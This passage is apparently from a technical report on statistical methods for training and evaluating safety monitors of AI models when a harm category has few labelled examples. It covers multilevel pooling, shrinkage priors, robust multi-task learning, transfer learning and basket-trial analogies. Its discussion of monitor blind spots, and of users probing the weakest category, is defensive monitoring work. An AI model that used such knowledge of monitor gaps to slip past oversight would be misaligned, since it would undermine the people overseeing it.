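Multiplying each category's own block by τ/s before training lets the two spreads vary independently. It also changes how much sharing a category adds to the similarity between two examples. In Daumé's version, two examples from the same category count as twice as similar as they would if they came from different categories. With τ/s = 0.1, they count as only 1% more similar.

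Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil's regularised multi-task learning uses the same split into shared weights and departures, with separate penalties on the two, for support vector machines. These replace the logistic penalty with one that is zero for examples on the correct side by a sufficient margin. For either kind of classifier, solving for w_0 and substituting it back turns the two penalties into

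[Σ_k |w_k|² + (s²/τ²) · Σ_{j<k} |w_j − w_k|²] / (2(τ² + K·s²)).

This formula no longer contains the shared weights. It penalizes the size of each detector and the distance between every pair of detectors.

Daumé tested feature copying on labelling tasks in language processing, such as marking parts of speech. His classifier, an averaged perceptron, has no explicit penalty, so feature copying matches the multilevel model only approximately. For abstracts from the medical database PubMed, the error rate was 4.15% when he trained on the abstracts alone and 5.43% when he added a much larger set of newspaper text without distinguishing the two, a case of negative transfer. When he copied the features before training on both sets, the error rate fell to 3.61%.

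The method did badly on eight sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from different genres. On one of them, the error was 6.59% with that section's data alone, 3.14% with all the data pooled and 4.89% with copied features. Daumé suggests that these sections resemble the other data so closely that separate copies don't help. He recommends the method for cases where the target's own data give a slightly better detector than the sources' data. A harm category with ten positive examples will often not meet that condition.

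Stronger pooling may fix this. Finkel and Manning tuned the two spreads separately on development data and chose s = 1 and τ = 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.99. They compared four approaches on finding names and on parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. In the table, the name-finding rows show F1 for the better of two versions of each approach, and the parsing rows show accuracy for the two smallest of six sources.

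| Data set | Training data | Separate | Pooled | Multilevel, τ = s | Multilevel, τ = 0.1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, MUC-6 | 165,082 words | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Names, MUC-7 | 89,644 words | 75.3 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| Names, CoNLL | 203,261 words | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Parsing, MNB | 509 sentences | 77.1 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| Parsing, NBC | 552 sentences | 76.2 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 85.3 |

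In parsing, the version with equal spreads did worse than simple pooling on all six sources. The tighter version did better than pooling on three and worse on three, by half a point at most. For the two smallest sources, pooled training scored at least nine points higher than separate training, and partial pooling changed little beyond that. Even those sources had over 500 training sentences, so neither study tested data nearly as scarce as a new harm category's.

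An operator who already runs a general monitor can use a simpler, two-step version that keeps the monitor's weights w_0 fixed and trains the gambling detector with a penalty on |w − w_0|². This approach came second in most of Daumé's comparisons. Daumé attributes the joint fit's advantage to adjusting both sets of weights together, but ten positive examples would hardly move w_0, so the two versions should give nearly the same gambling detector.

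### Estimating the between-category spread

The penalised fit can't be used alone to choose τ, because a larger τ always lets the detectors fit their training data at least as well, which leads to no pooling. Using the full normal density, including the constant that depends on τ, leads instead to complete pooling whatever the data, because the density grows without limit as τ shrinks when every departure is zero.

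Cross-validation avoids both problems. The operator sets aside some labelled examples, fits the detectors with each of several values of τ, and keeps the value whose detectors best predict the set-aside labels. The gambling category has too few positives to set enough aside, so operators usually choose one τ for all categories. Finkel and Manning tried a different value for each source of text and found no improvement.

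Large categories will dominate such a test, and τ matters least for them. The batting averages had a related problem, because players with many at-bats made the estimated spread too small for everyone else. The operator could instead simulate the shortage by training on ten randomly chosen cybercrime positives together with the full data of the other categories, testing on the remaining 7,611, and repeating this with other draws and other large categories. This finds the τ that works best for a category with ten positives, provided that gambling differs from the other categories about as much as the large ones do.

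The other common method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over all the weights that a given τ allows:

p(data | τ) = ∫ p(data | weights) · p(weights | τ) d(weights).

If τ is too small, it rules out the weights that would fit the unusual categories. If τ is too large, most of the weights it allows fit badly, which lowers the average fit. The best value lies between these extremes, and the method finds it without held-out examples. For logistic regression the integral has no exact formula, so software approximates it or draws random samples of the weights.

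Neither method can learn much from a few categories. Each category has only one offset. Even if the operator knew all 14 offsets exactly and they followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their spread would run from 0.72 to 1.61 times the estimate. With five categories, it would run from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. Each category has thousands of weights, which makes τ look far more certain. But that certainty assumes categories differ equally in every direction of h(x), and they probably differ a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most.

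With so little information, it helps to put a prior on τ (a distribution of plausible values, set beforehand) and average the results over τ instead of picking one value. With few categories, a single estimate of τ is often exactly zero, which would give gambling's own examples no weight in the gambling detector. Averaging gives them some weight because it includes small positive values of τ.

The conventional choice was long an inverse-gamma prior on the variance, mainly because it simplifies the calculation. Its density falls to zero at τ = 0, so it excludes complete pooling even when the data support it. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows serious problems with the supposedly neutral versions of this prior and recommends a uniform prior on τ in general and a half-t prior when there are few groups. A half-t density is highest at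 zero and declines slowly, so it permits strong pooling without ruling out large differences. Polson and Scott, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy, a member of the half-t family, as the default.

Simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mostly support this advice. In most settings, the half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread, τ, but the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. For a safety team with 14 categories, bias in τ matters more than wider intervals because it changes how far every rare category's estimate moves.

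### Extra levels from a harm taxonomy

A single shared centre treats all pairs of categories alike, but a policy usually suggests groups. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons belong together, and gambling might go with fraud. A further level expresses this:

w_k = w_0 + u_g + v_k,

where u_g is a departure that all the categories in group g have in common. If the variances at the three levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the assumed correlation between two categories is 0.75 within a group and 0.5 across groups. A rare category then moves toward its own group first. Finkel and Manning describe such trees for text and speech, and in Daumé's scheme an extra level means one more block of copied features per group.

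The closest test with rare categories comes from object recognition. In *Learning to Share Visual Appearance for Multiclass Object Detection*, Salakhutdinov, Torralba and Tenenbaum (2011) used multilevel logistic regression to detect 200 kinds of object in photographs. As with harm categories, a few kinds had many examples and most had few. Each image had about 5,000 features and most kinds had fewer than 200 training examples, so for most kinds the weights far outnumbered the examples. They compared separate detectors with a model that had one shared level and a model that had two, where the second level grouped objects that look alike.

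Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015) summarise the outcome in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*. Both multilevel versions improved accuracy for most objects and lowered it for some. Using two levels instead of one always made the gains from sharing larger, and almost always made the losses larger too. Accuracy rose most for objects that look like common ones and fell most for categories such as "umbrella" and "merchandise", which resemble little else in the collection.

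Adding a group level therefore makes the choice of groups matter more. Policy writers group harms by subject or by law, but a probe's weights depend on how the monitored model represents those harms, which researchers can measure. Iris Content Guard's detection rates for chemical and biological weapons differ by about 20 points, although any taxonomy would put the two side by side. Detection rates are not weights, but a gap this large suggests that the labels are a poor guide to the weights a detector needs.

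Each added level also adds a spread to estimate from the same data. If 14 categories form four groups, the model must estimate the spread between groups from only four values, and an interval like the one for the offsets runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

### When separate detectors do better

Huggins and Tenenbaum wanted to explain why sharing helped some objects and harmed others. They consider a learner that predicts examples one at a time, where the loss on each is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. They prove an upper limit on the regret of a multilevel model and compare it with the limit for a flat one, which gives every category an independent prior with the same total variance. The multilevel limit grows with the distances between the categories' best weights, much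 as the pairwise penalty above does.

They work out the case of two categories with ρ = 0.5, one with a great deal of data and the other with only two examples. The multilevel limit is lower when

4 · |w_1 − w_2|² ≤ |w_1|² + |w_2|² + a,

where w_1 and w_2 are the best weights for the two categories and the allowance a is small for a detector with thousands of weights. Without a, two weight vectors of equal length satisfy the condition when the angle between them is less than about 41 degrees. At larger angles the flat model may have the lower limit. With two visual levels, distances within a group add more to the regret than distances between groups, which fits the large losses for objects that resembled nothing else in their group.

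The result compares guarantees, and a lower guarantee does not prove a lower error. An operator also cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on the best weights for the rare category, and ten positives are too few to estimate them. The result does offer a criterion for choosing between the models, which is that sharing should depend on how similar the weights are. A shortage of data is not enough to justify sharing. Huggins and Tenenbaum also analyse heavy-tailed priors, which let a category with very different weights avoid being pulled toward the others.

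### Sharing a few directions instead of a centre

The multilevel model assumes that the categories' weights lie near a common point. They could instead lie near a common plane, far apart from one another but made from the same few ingredients. Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil, in *Multi-Task Feature Learning*, present a method that learns such a low-dimensional representation from many related tasks. In its simplest form,

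w_k = A · θ_k,

where A is a matrix whose r columns are directions that all categories share and θ_k holds category k's r coefficients. If h(x) has 4,000 numbers and r is 5, gambling has to estimate five coefficients and an offset from its ten positives, instead of 4,000 weights. One direction might track deception and another physical danger, and two categories could use the same direction with opposite signs. Iris Content Guard's shared network with 14 outputs works on a similar principle, since every output puts its own weights on the same learned features.

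But badly fitting categories can distort A for all the categories. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) proposes a remedy. The method first fits each task alone and puts the resulting weight vectors side by side in a matrix. It then uses a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the matrix they account for, keeps those above a threshold, and refits each task using only them. Finally, it fits each task once more in the full space, with a penalty on the distance from the restricted fit.

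The last step acts as a fallback. If the shared directions fit a task poorly, the task's estimate can move away from them to fit its own data, and Huang and colleagues prove that its error is then of the same order as that of a separate fit. In simulations with 100 tasks, their method beat separate fitting even when 80% of the tasks were unrelated to the rest. Pooling all the data gave the largest errors.

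The proofs require more examples per task than there are features, and the simulations had 150 examples for 80 features. A harm category with ten positives and thousands of weights is far outside that range. The first step would give it a nearly meaningless weight vector, and falling back to the error of a separate fit would not help, because that error is the original problem. An operator could learn the directions from the large categories alone and fit only θ_k for gambling, but 14 categories supply at most 14 directions, and whatever is peculiar to gambling may lie outside their span. Multilevel shrinkage does not have that limit, because v_k can point in any direction that gambling's examples support.

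## Protecting a category that differs from the rest

The methods described so far pull a rare category toward the others, most strongly when it has few examples. If the category is different, those few examples carry too little weight to correct the resulting error.

### Exchangeability and how it fails

Partial pooling assumes the categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. Formally, the joint distribution of their true rates stays the same however the categories are reordered (Zhou and Ji, 2024, *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*). One category's true rate can still be far from the rest, as long as nobody could have said beforehand which category it would be.

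People can often tell in advance that a harm category will differ from the rest. Sangfor's staff noticed gambling because their guardrail was letting the requests through. A category added to the policy because the monitor missed it will probably have a lower detection rate than the existing categories. The operator may also know that the training data contain nothing on the subject.

Knowledge of how a category differs can go into the model. Under partial exchangeability, each group of categories has its own shared distribution. If harms missing from the training data form one group, their estimates shrink toward that group's average. For a feature that varies by degree, such as the number of training examples, estimates can shrink toward a regression line instead, and then only the departures from the line have to be exchangeable.

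The operator could also pool the difference between a new monitor and an old one on the same requests, instead of the new monitor's performance alone. This would remove some of the variation that arises because certain harms are hard for any monitor. Cancer researchers often pool the improvement over the usual treatment instead of the response rate for a similar reason, since some cancers respond poorly to every drug.

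Even if the categories are exchangeable, the shared distribution may have the wrong shape. Under a normal distribution with the mean and spread found for Iris Content Guard, the probability of a true detection rate below 40% is less than one in ten million. A model that starts from this distribution will treat almost any low result as chance variation.

### Four caught out of ten

Suppose the operator adds a category for wildlife trafficking, and Iris Content Guard catches four of the first ten confirmed requests. With the monitor's overall rate of 78.6% and the spread of about 7 points calculated earlier, ten positives again get a weight of 0.23, so the partially pooled estimate is

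0.23 × 40% + 0.77 × 78.6% ≈ 70%.

The model's 95% range is about 57% to 82%. The Wilson interval for the category's ten requests alone is 17% to 69%, so the pooled estimate lies just above it. If the true rate is 40%, the typical error is about 30 points with shrinkage and 15 points without it. With shrinkage, the safety team would then believe that the monitor catches most requests about wildlife trafficking when it misses most of them.

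Catching four out of ten requests could still be bad luck. If the category comes from the same distribution as the other 14, the monitor would catch four or fewer out of ten about one time in fifty. A team that adds categories regularly will sometimes see this happen, and an estimate that ignores the other categories would then be much too low.

### A cap on the shift

Efron and Morris (1972) proposed a compromise called limited translation. The analyst calculates the shrinkage estimate as usual but never lets it move further than a fixed cap c from the category's own rate:

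size of shift = min(c, (1 − w) · |μ − y|).

With ten positives, one standard error is 13 points if the noise variance is calculated from the pooled rate. Plain shrinkage would move the wildlife estimate by 30 points. Capping the move at one standard error gives an estimate of 53%.

According to Efron and Morris, such compromises lose only a small fraction of the savings in total squared error, and that roughly holds here. Under the normal model with the Iris spread, the cap loses about 11% of the savings for a category with ten positives. The typical error is 7.3 points with the cap, 6.3 with plain shrinkage and 13.0 with no pooling. But if the true rate is 40%, the cap reduces the typical error from 30 points to 19. For a category very far from the rest, the expected squared error with the cap is about twice that of the category's own observed rate, whereas with plain shrinkage it keeps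 growing with the distance.

A cap of one standard error doesn't change the estimate for chemical weapons, because plain shrinkage moves it by only 3.1 points and the standard error, with 157 positives, is 3.3. An operator who thinks even that shift raises the estimate too much could halve the cap, which would give 63% instead of 64%.

### Heavy tails and mixtures

Instead of capping the result, the analyst can choose a shared distribution that allows for outliers. With a normal distribution, the pull on a true rate is proportional to its distance d from the mean. With a t-distribution, which has heavier tails, the pull is proportional to

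(ν + 1) · d / (ν · s² + d²),

where s is the scale and ν (nu) controls how heavy the tails are. This pull grows with distance at first, reaches its maximum at d = s√ν and then fades. With ν = 3 and a scale of 7 points, it is strongest about 12 points from the mean. The wildlife estimate becomes about 60%. It remains well above 40% because ten requests leave a fair chance that the true rate is close to the others.

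The exchangeable/non-exchangeable model, which Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues introduced for clinical trials, is a mixture in which the analyst explicitly sets the probability π that each category belongs to the shared distribution rather than being estimated separately. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, note that analysts rarely have good grounds for a particular π and usually set it to 0.5.

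Suppose the shared distribution is a beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1, with the mean and spread of the Iris data. If wildlife trafficking belongs with the other categories, the probability of exactly four catches out of ten is 1.6%. If it stands alone and every true rate is equally likely beforehand, each count from zero to ten has a probability of one in eleven, or 9.1%. Starting from even odds, the probability that it belongs with the others is therefore 1.6 / (1.6 + 9.1), or about 15%. The estimated catch rate is 69% if it belongs and 42% if it stands alone, and weighting these by 15% and 85% gives 46%.

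The answer depends heavily on π. An operator who starts out 90% sure that the category belongs ends up 61% sure, with an estimate of about 59%.

| Estimate | 4 of 10 caught | 8 of 10 caught | 40 of 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rate | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Plain shrinkage | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Cap of one standard error | 53% | 79% | 44% |
| t-distribution, ν = 3 | 60% | 79% | 42% |
| Mixture, π = 0.5 | 46% | 78% | 40% |

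For an ordinary result such as eight out of ten, the choice of method hardly matters. After 100 requests, the t-distribution and the mixture barely adjust a clear outlier's rate, while plain shrinkage still overstates it by ten points. The methods disagree most at four out of ten, where it is unclear from the data whether the category is unusual. Underestimating the rate then leads to some unnecessary work on the monitor, while overestimating it leaves a gap that nobody is trying to close. For a serious harm, overestimating is usually worse, which favours using the mixture or collecting more requests.

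### Bounding the pull on a detector's weights

The same idea extends from detection rates to whole detectors. The multilevel model penalises the squared distance between a category's weights and the shared ones, so the pull doubles when the distance doubles. Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, leave the distance unsquared. Their method minimises

Σ_k n_k · [f_k(w_k) + λ_k · |w_k − β|],

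where f_k is the average penalty for wrong scores on category k's n_k examples, β is a common centre, and λ_k sets the strength of the pull. They recommend λ_k = c · √(D/n_k), where D is the number of weights and c is a single constant for all categories, which the analyst can choose by cross-validation.

The pull now has the same strength λ_k at every distance. At the common centre β, the gradient for a category is the average of (p − y) · h(x) over its examples, where p is the score and y is the label. Its length measures how strongly the category's own data push its weights away from the centre. If the length is below λ_k, the category stays at β and uses the common detector. If it is above λ_k, the weights move away until the push has fallen to λ_k. Similar categories therefore merge completely, and an unusual one ends up within 2λ_k/ρ of the detector it would have had alone, where ρ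 is a lower bound on how sharply the average penalty curves around its minimum.

For a single detection rate, with the centre at 78.6% and λ at one standard error, the method gives 53% for wildlife trafficking, the same as the cap. Gambling, with eight out of ten detected, merges with the centre and gets exactly 78.6%.

Chemical weapons alone lowered the pooled Iris rate by two points. Duan and Wang's method also puts a fixed limit on how strongly any one category can pull the centre, so the other categories keep their guarantee even if an outlier's data are badly corrupted, for example by unreliable labels.

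Suppose that all but a fraction ε of m categories have true weights within a distance δ of a common point, and that each has n examples. Duan and Wang prove that the average squared error is at most of the order of

D/(mn) + min(δ², D/n) + ε · D/n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. A separate fit has an error of order D/n. If 13 of 14 categories had identical weights and one were arbitrary, the first and third terms would each be a fourteenth of that and the second would be zero, so the total would be about a seventh of the error of separate fits. The analyst doesn't need to know δ, ε or which category is the outlier.

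The proof requires more examples per category than there are weights, so it doesn't apply to a harm-monitoring probe with thousands of weights and ten positives. Duan and Wang point out that even when the method adapts correctly, nobody can calculate the error bound from the data, because δ is too hard to estimate. An operator would still need held-out examples to find out whether pooling had helped.

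The constants in the theory are also too large to use in practice. For estimating simple averages, the theorem uses a λ of at least 18 standard errors when there are 15 categories. With ten positives, that is more than 200 percentage points, so every category would merge. Cross-validation gives a more useful value of λ.

A constant pull also keeps the estimate for an obvious outlier λ away from its own rate, however far that rate is from the others. Okazaki and Kawano (2024) object to this kind of restriction in *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties*. They give each task an extra "outlier" term, with a penalty that can level off for large departures, and sort the remaining tasks into several clusters instead of one. The drawback is that the optimisation problem may have several local solutions.

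### Do the conditions hold for model activations?

Duan and Wang's guarantee weakens when h(x) hardly varies in some directions, because the data then provide little information about the weights in those directions and ρ is close to zero. When there are fewer examples than weights, some directions do not vary at all. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) addresses this problem by penalizing the root-mean-square difference between the two detectors' raw scores on category k's own examples, instead of |w_k − β|. Two detectors that score those examples similarly therefore count as close, even if their weights differ greatly.

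Kim proves that the resulting prediction error is never worse than the rate for separate fitting, up to logarithmic factors. Pooling helps only if the categories also satisfy a condition called balancedness, which requires that, in every direction, the examples of any one category vary at most B times as much as those of the similar categories do on average. A small B means the other categories contain information about every direction that matters for this one. The condition concerns only the inputs, so an operator could check it on a model's activations without new labels.

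In the most relevant experiment, thirty people carried a phone while walking, sitting, standing or lying down, and Kim trained one logistic classifier per person to recognise standing from the phone's sensor data. The data had 561 features and on average about 343 observations per person. Kim used 80% of the observations for training, so the weights outnumbered the training examples.

| Method | Test error |
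|---|---|
| Kim's method | 1.25% |
| Separate classifiers | 4.67% |
| Duan and Wang's method | 5.24% |
| One pooled classifier | 7.61% |

The theory doesn't fully explain this success. Kim reports an estimated B of about 30 and considers it far from the worst case. But the estimate cannot exceed 30, because it compares each person with the average of all 30 people, including that person. At that value, the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain over separate fitting.

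Activation probes, like the phone data, have more weights than examples, and Kim's logistic version matches the form of a probe. But the comparison fails for a category with only ten positives. With 4,000 weights and 20 examples, the ratio of weights to examples, D/n, is 200, and a bound of that order is too loose to rule anything out. The logistic theorem also requires the slope of σ to stay above a fixed positive value. That slope is p(1 − p), which is only 0.001 at a score of 0.999, and probes that separate their training data almost perfectly produce many such scores.

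Adding 1,750 harmless texts as negatives to the ten positives lowers D/n to about 2.3, but the distance between detectors then depends almost entirely on how they score harmless texts. Using the same negatives for every category also violates the proofs' assumption that the data sets are independent. In directions where none of the category's examples vary, neither the data nor the penalty determines the category's weights, so the operator should keep the shared weights there. Kim's experiments cover synthetic and sensor data, so a test on activations would have to show whether the gain holds with so few positives.

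### What cancer trials have found

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for years. A basket trial gives one drug to patients with several types of cancer, usually because their tumours share a mutation. Each type is a "basket", and rare types contribute few patients. A patient who responds to the drug is like a harmful request that the monitor catches. Declaring the drug effective in a basket where it doesn't work is like approving a monitor for a category it mostly misses.

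Zhou and Ji simulated 1,000 trials for each situation, with four baskets of 20 patients in each trial. The response rate was 20% in baskets where the drug did not work and usually 35% where it did. They compared separate analyses with a normal multilevel model under two priors, one allowing moderate borrowing between baskets and one encouraging strong borrowing. They set each method's threshold so that a drug that did not work in any basket would have a 5% chance of passing in at least one. In the table, power is the chance of recognising a basket where the drug works.

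| Where the drug works | Measure | No borrowing | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four baskets | Power | 26% | 54% | 79% |
| Three of four | Power in those three | 26% | 44% | 62% |
| Three of four | False positives in the fourth | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| One of four | Power in that one | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| One of four | False positives in each other basket | 1% | 3% | 8% |

Strong borrowing triples the power when the baskets are alike. But when one basket differs, the drug wrongly passes there in a third of the trials. A stricter threshold prevents this, but strong borrowing then rarely detects a drug that works in only one basket. When Zhou and Ji limited the chance of any false positive to 5% in all six simulated situations, strong borrowing recognised a single effective basket only 4% of the time, compared with 27% for separate analyses. Moderate borrowing still raised power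 from 26% to about 40% when the drug worked in every basket.

Zhou and Ji conclude that borrowing remains useful where the drug's mechanism gives reason to expect similar effects. In a trial of larotrectinib, a drug that targets a specific gene fusion, researchers completely pooled the data from 55 patients with 12 types of cancer. The fusion drives these cancers, and 75% of the patients responded. For harm categories, the comparable evidence would be that the monitored model represents them similarly.

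Daniells and colleagues tested the mixture model on five baskets of 13 patients, with response rates of 15% and 45% and 10,000 simulated trials per situation. They set the thresholds to give a 10% false-positive rate when the drug worked in none of the baskets. When the drug worked in four baskets, the mixture model's false-positive rate in the fifth was 16.1%. The plain multilevel model's rate was as high as 42.1% in trials with mixed results. The mixture model still kept some of the benefit of pooling. When the drug worked in all five baskets, its average power was 92.2%, compared with 88.0% for separate analyses.

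They also propose a modified mixture. It first sets aside any basket whose response rate differs from every other basket's by more than a cutoff, then sets π for the remaining baskets according to how similar their results are. With the strictest cutoff, the false positive rate in the odd basket fell to 11.2%, and power with five effective baskets was 89.8%.

Baskets are harder to protect when their sizes are unequal, and harm categories vary greatly in size. In simulations with between 7 and 20 patients per basket, when the drug failed only in the smallest basket, the false-positive rate was 27.6% with the ordinary mixture and 17.9% with the modified version using a looser cutoff. The strictest cutoff became nearly useless because it allows borrowing only between baskets with identical response rates, and baskets of different sizes seldom have identical rates.

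A small basket can provide little evidence about whether it differs from the others. In a trial of the drug vemurafenib, none of ten patients with colorectal cancer responded, while 40% of lung cancer patients did. Daniells and colleagues estimated the colorectal response rate at 0.9% from that basket's data alone, 9.7% with the plain multilevel model and 5.9% with the mixture. The mixture started with a 50% probability that each basket belonged with the others. After the data were included, that probability was still 50% for colorectal cancer, the highest of the five baskets, so the mixture did not identify the most unusual basket as an outlier.

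Pooling can hide a good result in the same way. *Basket trials in oncology* (Kasim, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 12 completed trials. In one trial, three baskets of eight patients each had no responses, and one of the eleven patients in the fourth basket, for ovarian or endometrial cancer, responded. A multilevel model designed to limit borrowing between dissimilar baskets still estimated a response rate of 2.9% for all four. The probability that the drug beat the 5% benchmark in the fourth basket fell from 62% to 17%. Nobody knows the true response rates, so the reanalysis can't show whether pooling made the estimate more accurate.

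Kasim and colleagues also reviewed 146 basket trials and found that very few used these borrowing methods. The evidence for the methods therefore comes mostly from simulations and reanalyses, and there is little experience of relying on them for actual decisions.

### Where monitors differ from drugs

Drug developers usually run a second trial that can catch mistakes from the first. Kasim and colleagues simulated a small basket trial with ten patients per cancer type, followed by a larger randomised trial for each type that passed. Borrowing information across cancer types let more ineffective uses through the first trial, but it only slightly raised the chance that one would pass both. A safety team could get a similar second check by using pooled estimates to decide which categories to examine first, then testing those categories on fresh requests. It would lose that check if it deployed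 the monitor on the pooled estimates alone.

People who want harmful answers can also look for the category where the monitor is weakest and send more requests there. A patient's tumour type, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well a drug treats it. The average over categories, which most of these methods improve, is therefore a weaker measure of a monitor's safety than of a drug's value.

If the ten requests are near-copies from one cluster of traffic, a mixture or t-distribution prior will treat one unusual prompt as an unusual category. Separate patients in a trial don't pose this problem. But a safety team can often write or collect another 50 requests within days, while a trial of a rare cancer can't recruit patients that quickly. With a result of four out of ten, those extra requests would usually help more than a better prior.

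The trials pool one response rate per basket, so they are evidence about pooling performance estimates, not about pooling a detector's weights. The same is true of the tests on language-model benchmarks.

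## Choosing which categories to learn from

The methods described so far are meant to improve the detectors for all categories at once. An operator who adds gambling to an existing policy usually needs to improve only the gambling detector, because the cybercrime and self-harm detectors already work. Statisticians call this problem transfer learning. Gambling is the target category, and the categories whose data help train its detector are the sources.

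When gambling is the only target, a better cybercrime detector can't make up for a worse gambling detector. Stein's theorem allows that trade because it concerns total error across categories. In transfer learning, the operator first chooses which categories to learn from, whereas a multilevel model includes them all and limits the damage from unusual ones.

### Fit on everything, then correct

Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, transfer in two steps. For logistic regression, they are:

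1. Fit one detector w to the target and source examples together, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights.
2. Keep w fixed and fit a correction δ to the target examples alone, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of δ. The final detector is w + δ.

The second step resembles training a gambling detector with a penalty on its squared distance from a general monitor, except that it penalizes absolute values instead of squares. This sets most entries of δ to exactly zero, so it suits a target that differs from the sources in only a few features. The squared penalty works better if gambling differs from fraud by a little in every entry of h(x).

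The first step also gives each example equal weight, while the shared centre of a multilevel model is an average over categories. If the operator uses cybercrime, offensive language and self-harm from the 14-category policy as sources, cybercrime supplies 42% of the positives and gambling 0.05%. The first fit is then a detector for the large categories, and δ has to supply everything specific to gambling.

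Tian and Feng prove a limit on the distance between the estimated and true target weights. Let n_T and n_S be the numbers of target and source examples, D the number of weights, and q the number of target weights that are not zero. Let Δ be the largest distance from the target's weights to those of any source, adding up absolute differences. Leaving out constants, the limit is

√(q · log D / (n_S + n_T)) + min(Δ, √Δ · (log D / n_T)^(1/4)).

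The first term is the noise in the shared fit, which falls as the sources grow. The second is the error from differences between the sources and the target. It never exceeds Δ, and more target data reduce it only slowly. Fitting on the target alone gives √(q · log D / n_T), so the limit for transfer is lower when the sources are much larger than the target and Δ is well below q · √(log D / n_T).

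That threshold is higher when the target has less data. Going from 200 target examples to 10 raises it by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so a rare category can gain from sources that would harm a common one. The proof also requires Δ to be well below √(n_T / log D), which is only about 1.6 for 20 examples and 4,000 weights. With so few examples, the formula is a guide and guarantees little. Tian and Feng also assume that the features vary in similar ways in the target and the sources. This may well be false for harm categories, since they differ in topic, and without this assumption the threshold falls by a factor of q.

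### Negative transfer

Negative transfer happens when source data make the target's detector worse than one trained on the target alone. Tian and Feng found several cases of it in a study of the 2020 US presidential election. They predicted which party won each county, using 1,081 predictors built from population, race and other county statistics. Each of eight states served in turn as the target, with the other 48 as sources. The table gives the percentage of test counties that each method got wrong, averaged over 500 random splits.

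| Target state | Target only | Simple pooling | Two steps, all sources | Two steps, selected sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Georgia | 7.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Illinois | 5.7 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Michigan | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Minnesota | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| Mississippi | 7.5 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| North Carolina | 15.6 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
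| Virginia | 9.5 | 21.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Simple pooling raised the error in four of the eight states and nearly tripled it in Mississippi. With the correction step, even using all 48 sources gave a lower error than the target-only fit in all eight states. Selecting sources then changed the error by at most 0.4 points, so almost all of the improvement came from the correction. But every target state had at least 75 counties, which left 60 or more for training. With only ten gambling requests, the correction would be much weaker, so a poor choice of sources would raise the error more.

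Selection mattered more in simulations with 2,000 features, of which 20 affected the target. The target had 200 examples, as did each of the ten sources. When only a few of the sources resembled the target, the two-step method with all ten did worse than the target-only fit. With selected sources, it did almost as well as a version given only the similar sources from the start. In smaller simulations, with 100 or 150 examples per data set and sources less similar to the target, selection did worse than that version.

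### A test for each source

Tian and Feng select sources by cross-validation. They split the target data into three parts, fit a detector on two of them, and calculate its average logistic penalty, or loss, on the third. Rotating the parts gives three losses, whose average is the baseline L_0. They then repeat the procedure with the data of source k added to each fit, which gives L_k. The source stays if

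L_k − L_0 ≤ C · max(σ̂, 0.01),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the three baseline losses and C is a constant, which they set to 2. A source may therefore raise the loss somewhat and still pass. The allowance grows with σ̂, and σ̂ is largest when the target has little data.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Source Heterogeneity for Cluster-Structured Transfer Learning*, consider C hard to calibrate. They start with only the sources for which L_k is no higher than L_0, then add others one at a time as long as the combined fit still beats the baseline. *Transfer learning under latent space model* (2025) keeps a source unless its loss is significantly higher than the baseline. Hardly any difference is significant when there is little data, so this rule also tends to accept sources.

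### What ten positives can distinguish

Suppose the operator has n gambling requests and equally many harmless texts, and the baseline detector has an average loss of 0.30. If the loss varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over one third of the data has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √(2n/3). Tian and Feng's allowance is twice that, or about 0.39 with 10 gambling requests and 0.09 with 200. With 10 requests, a source could therefore raise the detector's loss from 0.30 to 0.69 and still pass a typical test. An uninformative detector that gives every text a score of 0.5 has the same loss.

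The two detectors score the same texts, so the difference between their losses is less noisy than either loss. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 per text. The table shows how often a source would pass under each rule, accounting for the noise in σ̂, which is estimated from only three values. The calculation treats that noise as independent of the difference in losses and applies only the first stage of Yin and colleagues' rule.

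| True effect of the source on loss | Tian and Feng, 10 positives | Tian and Feng, 200 positives | Yin and colleagues, 10 positives | Yin and colleagues, 200 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.10 | 90% | 28% | 13% | under 1% |
| Raises it by 0.03 | 96% | 86% | 37% | 7% |
| Lowers it by 0.03 | 99% | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Lowers it by 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

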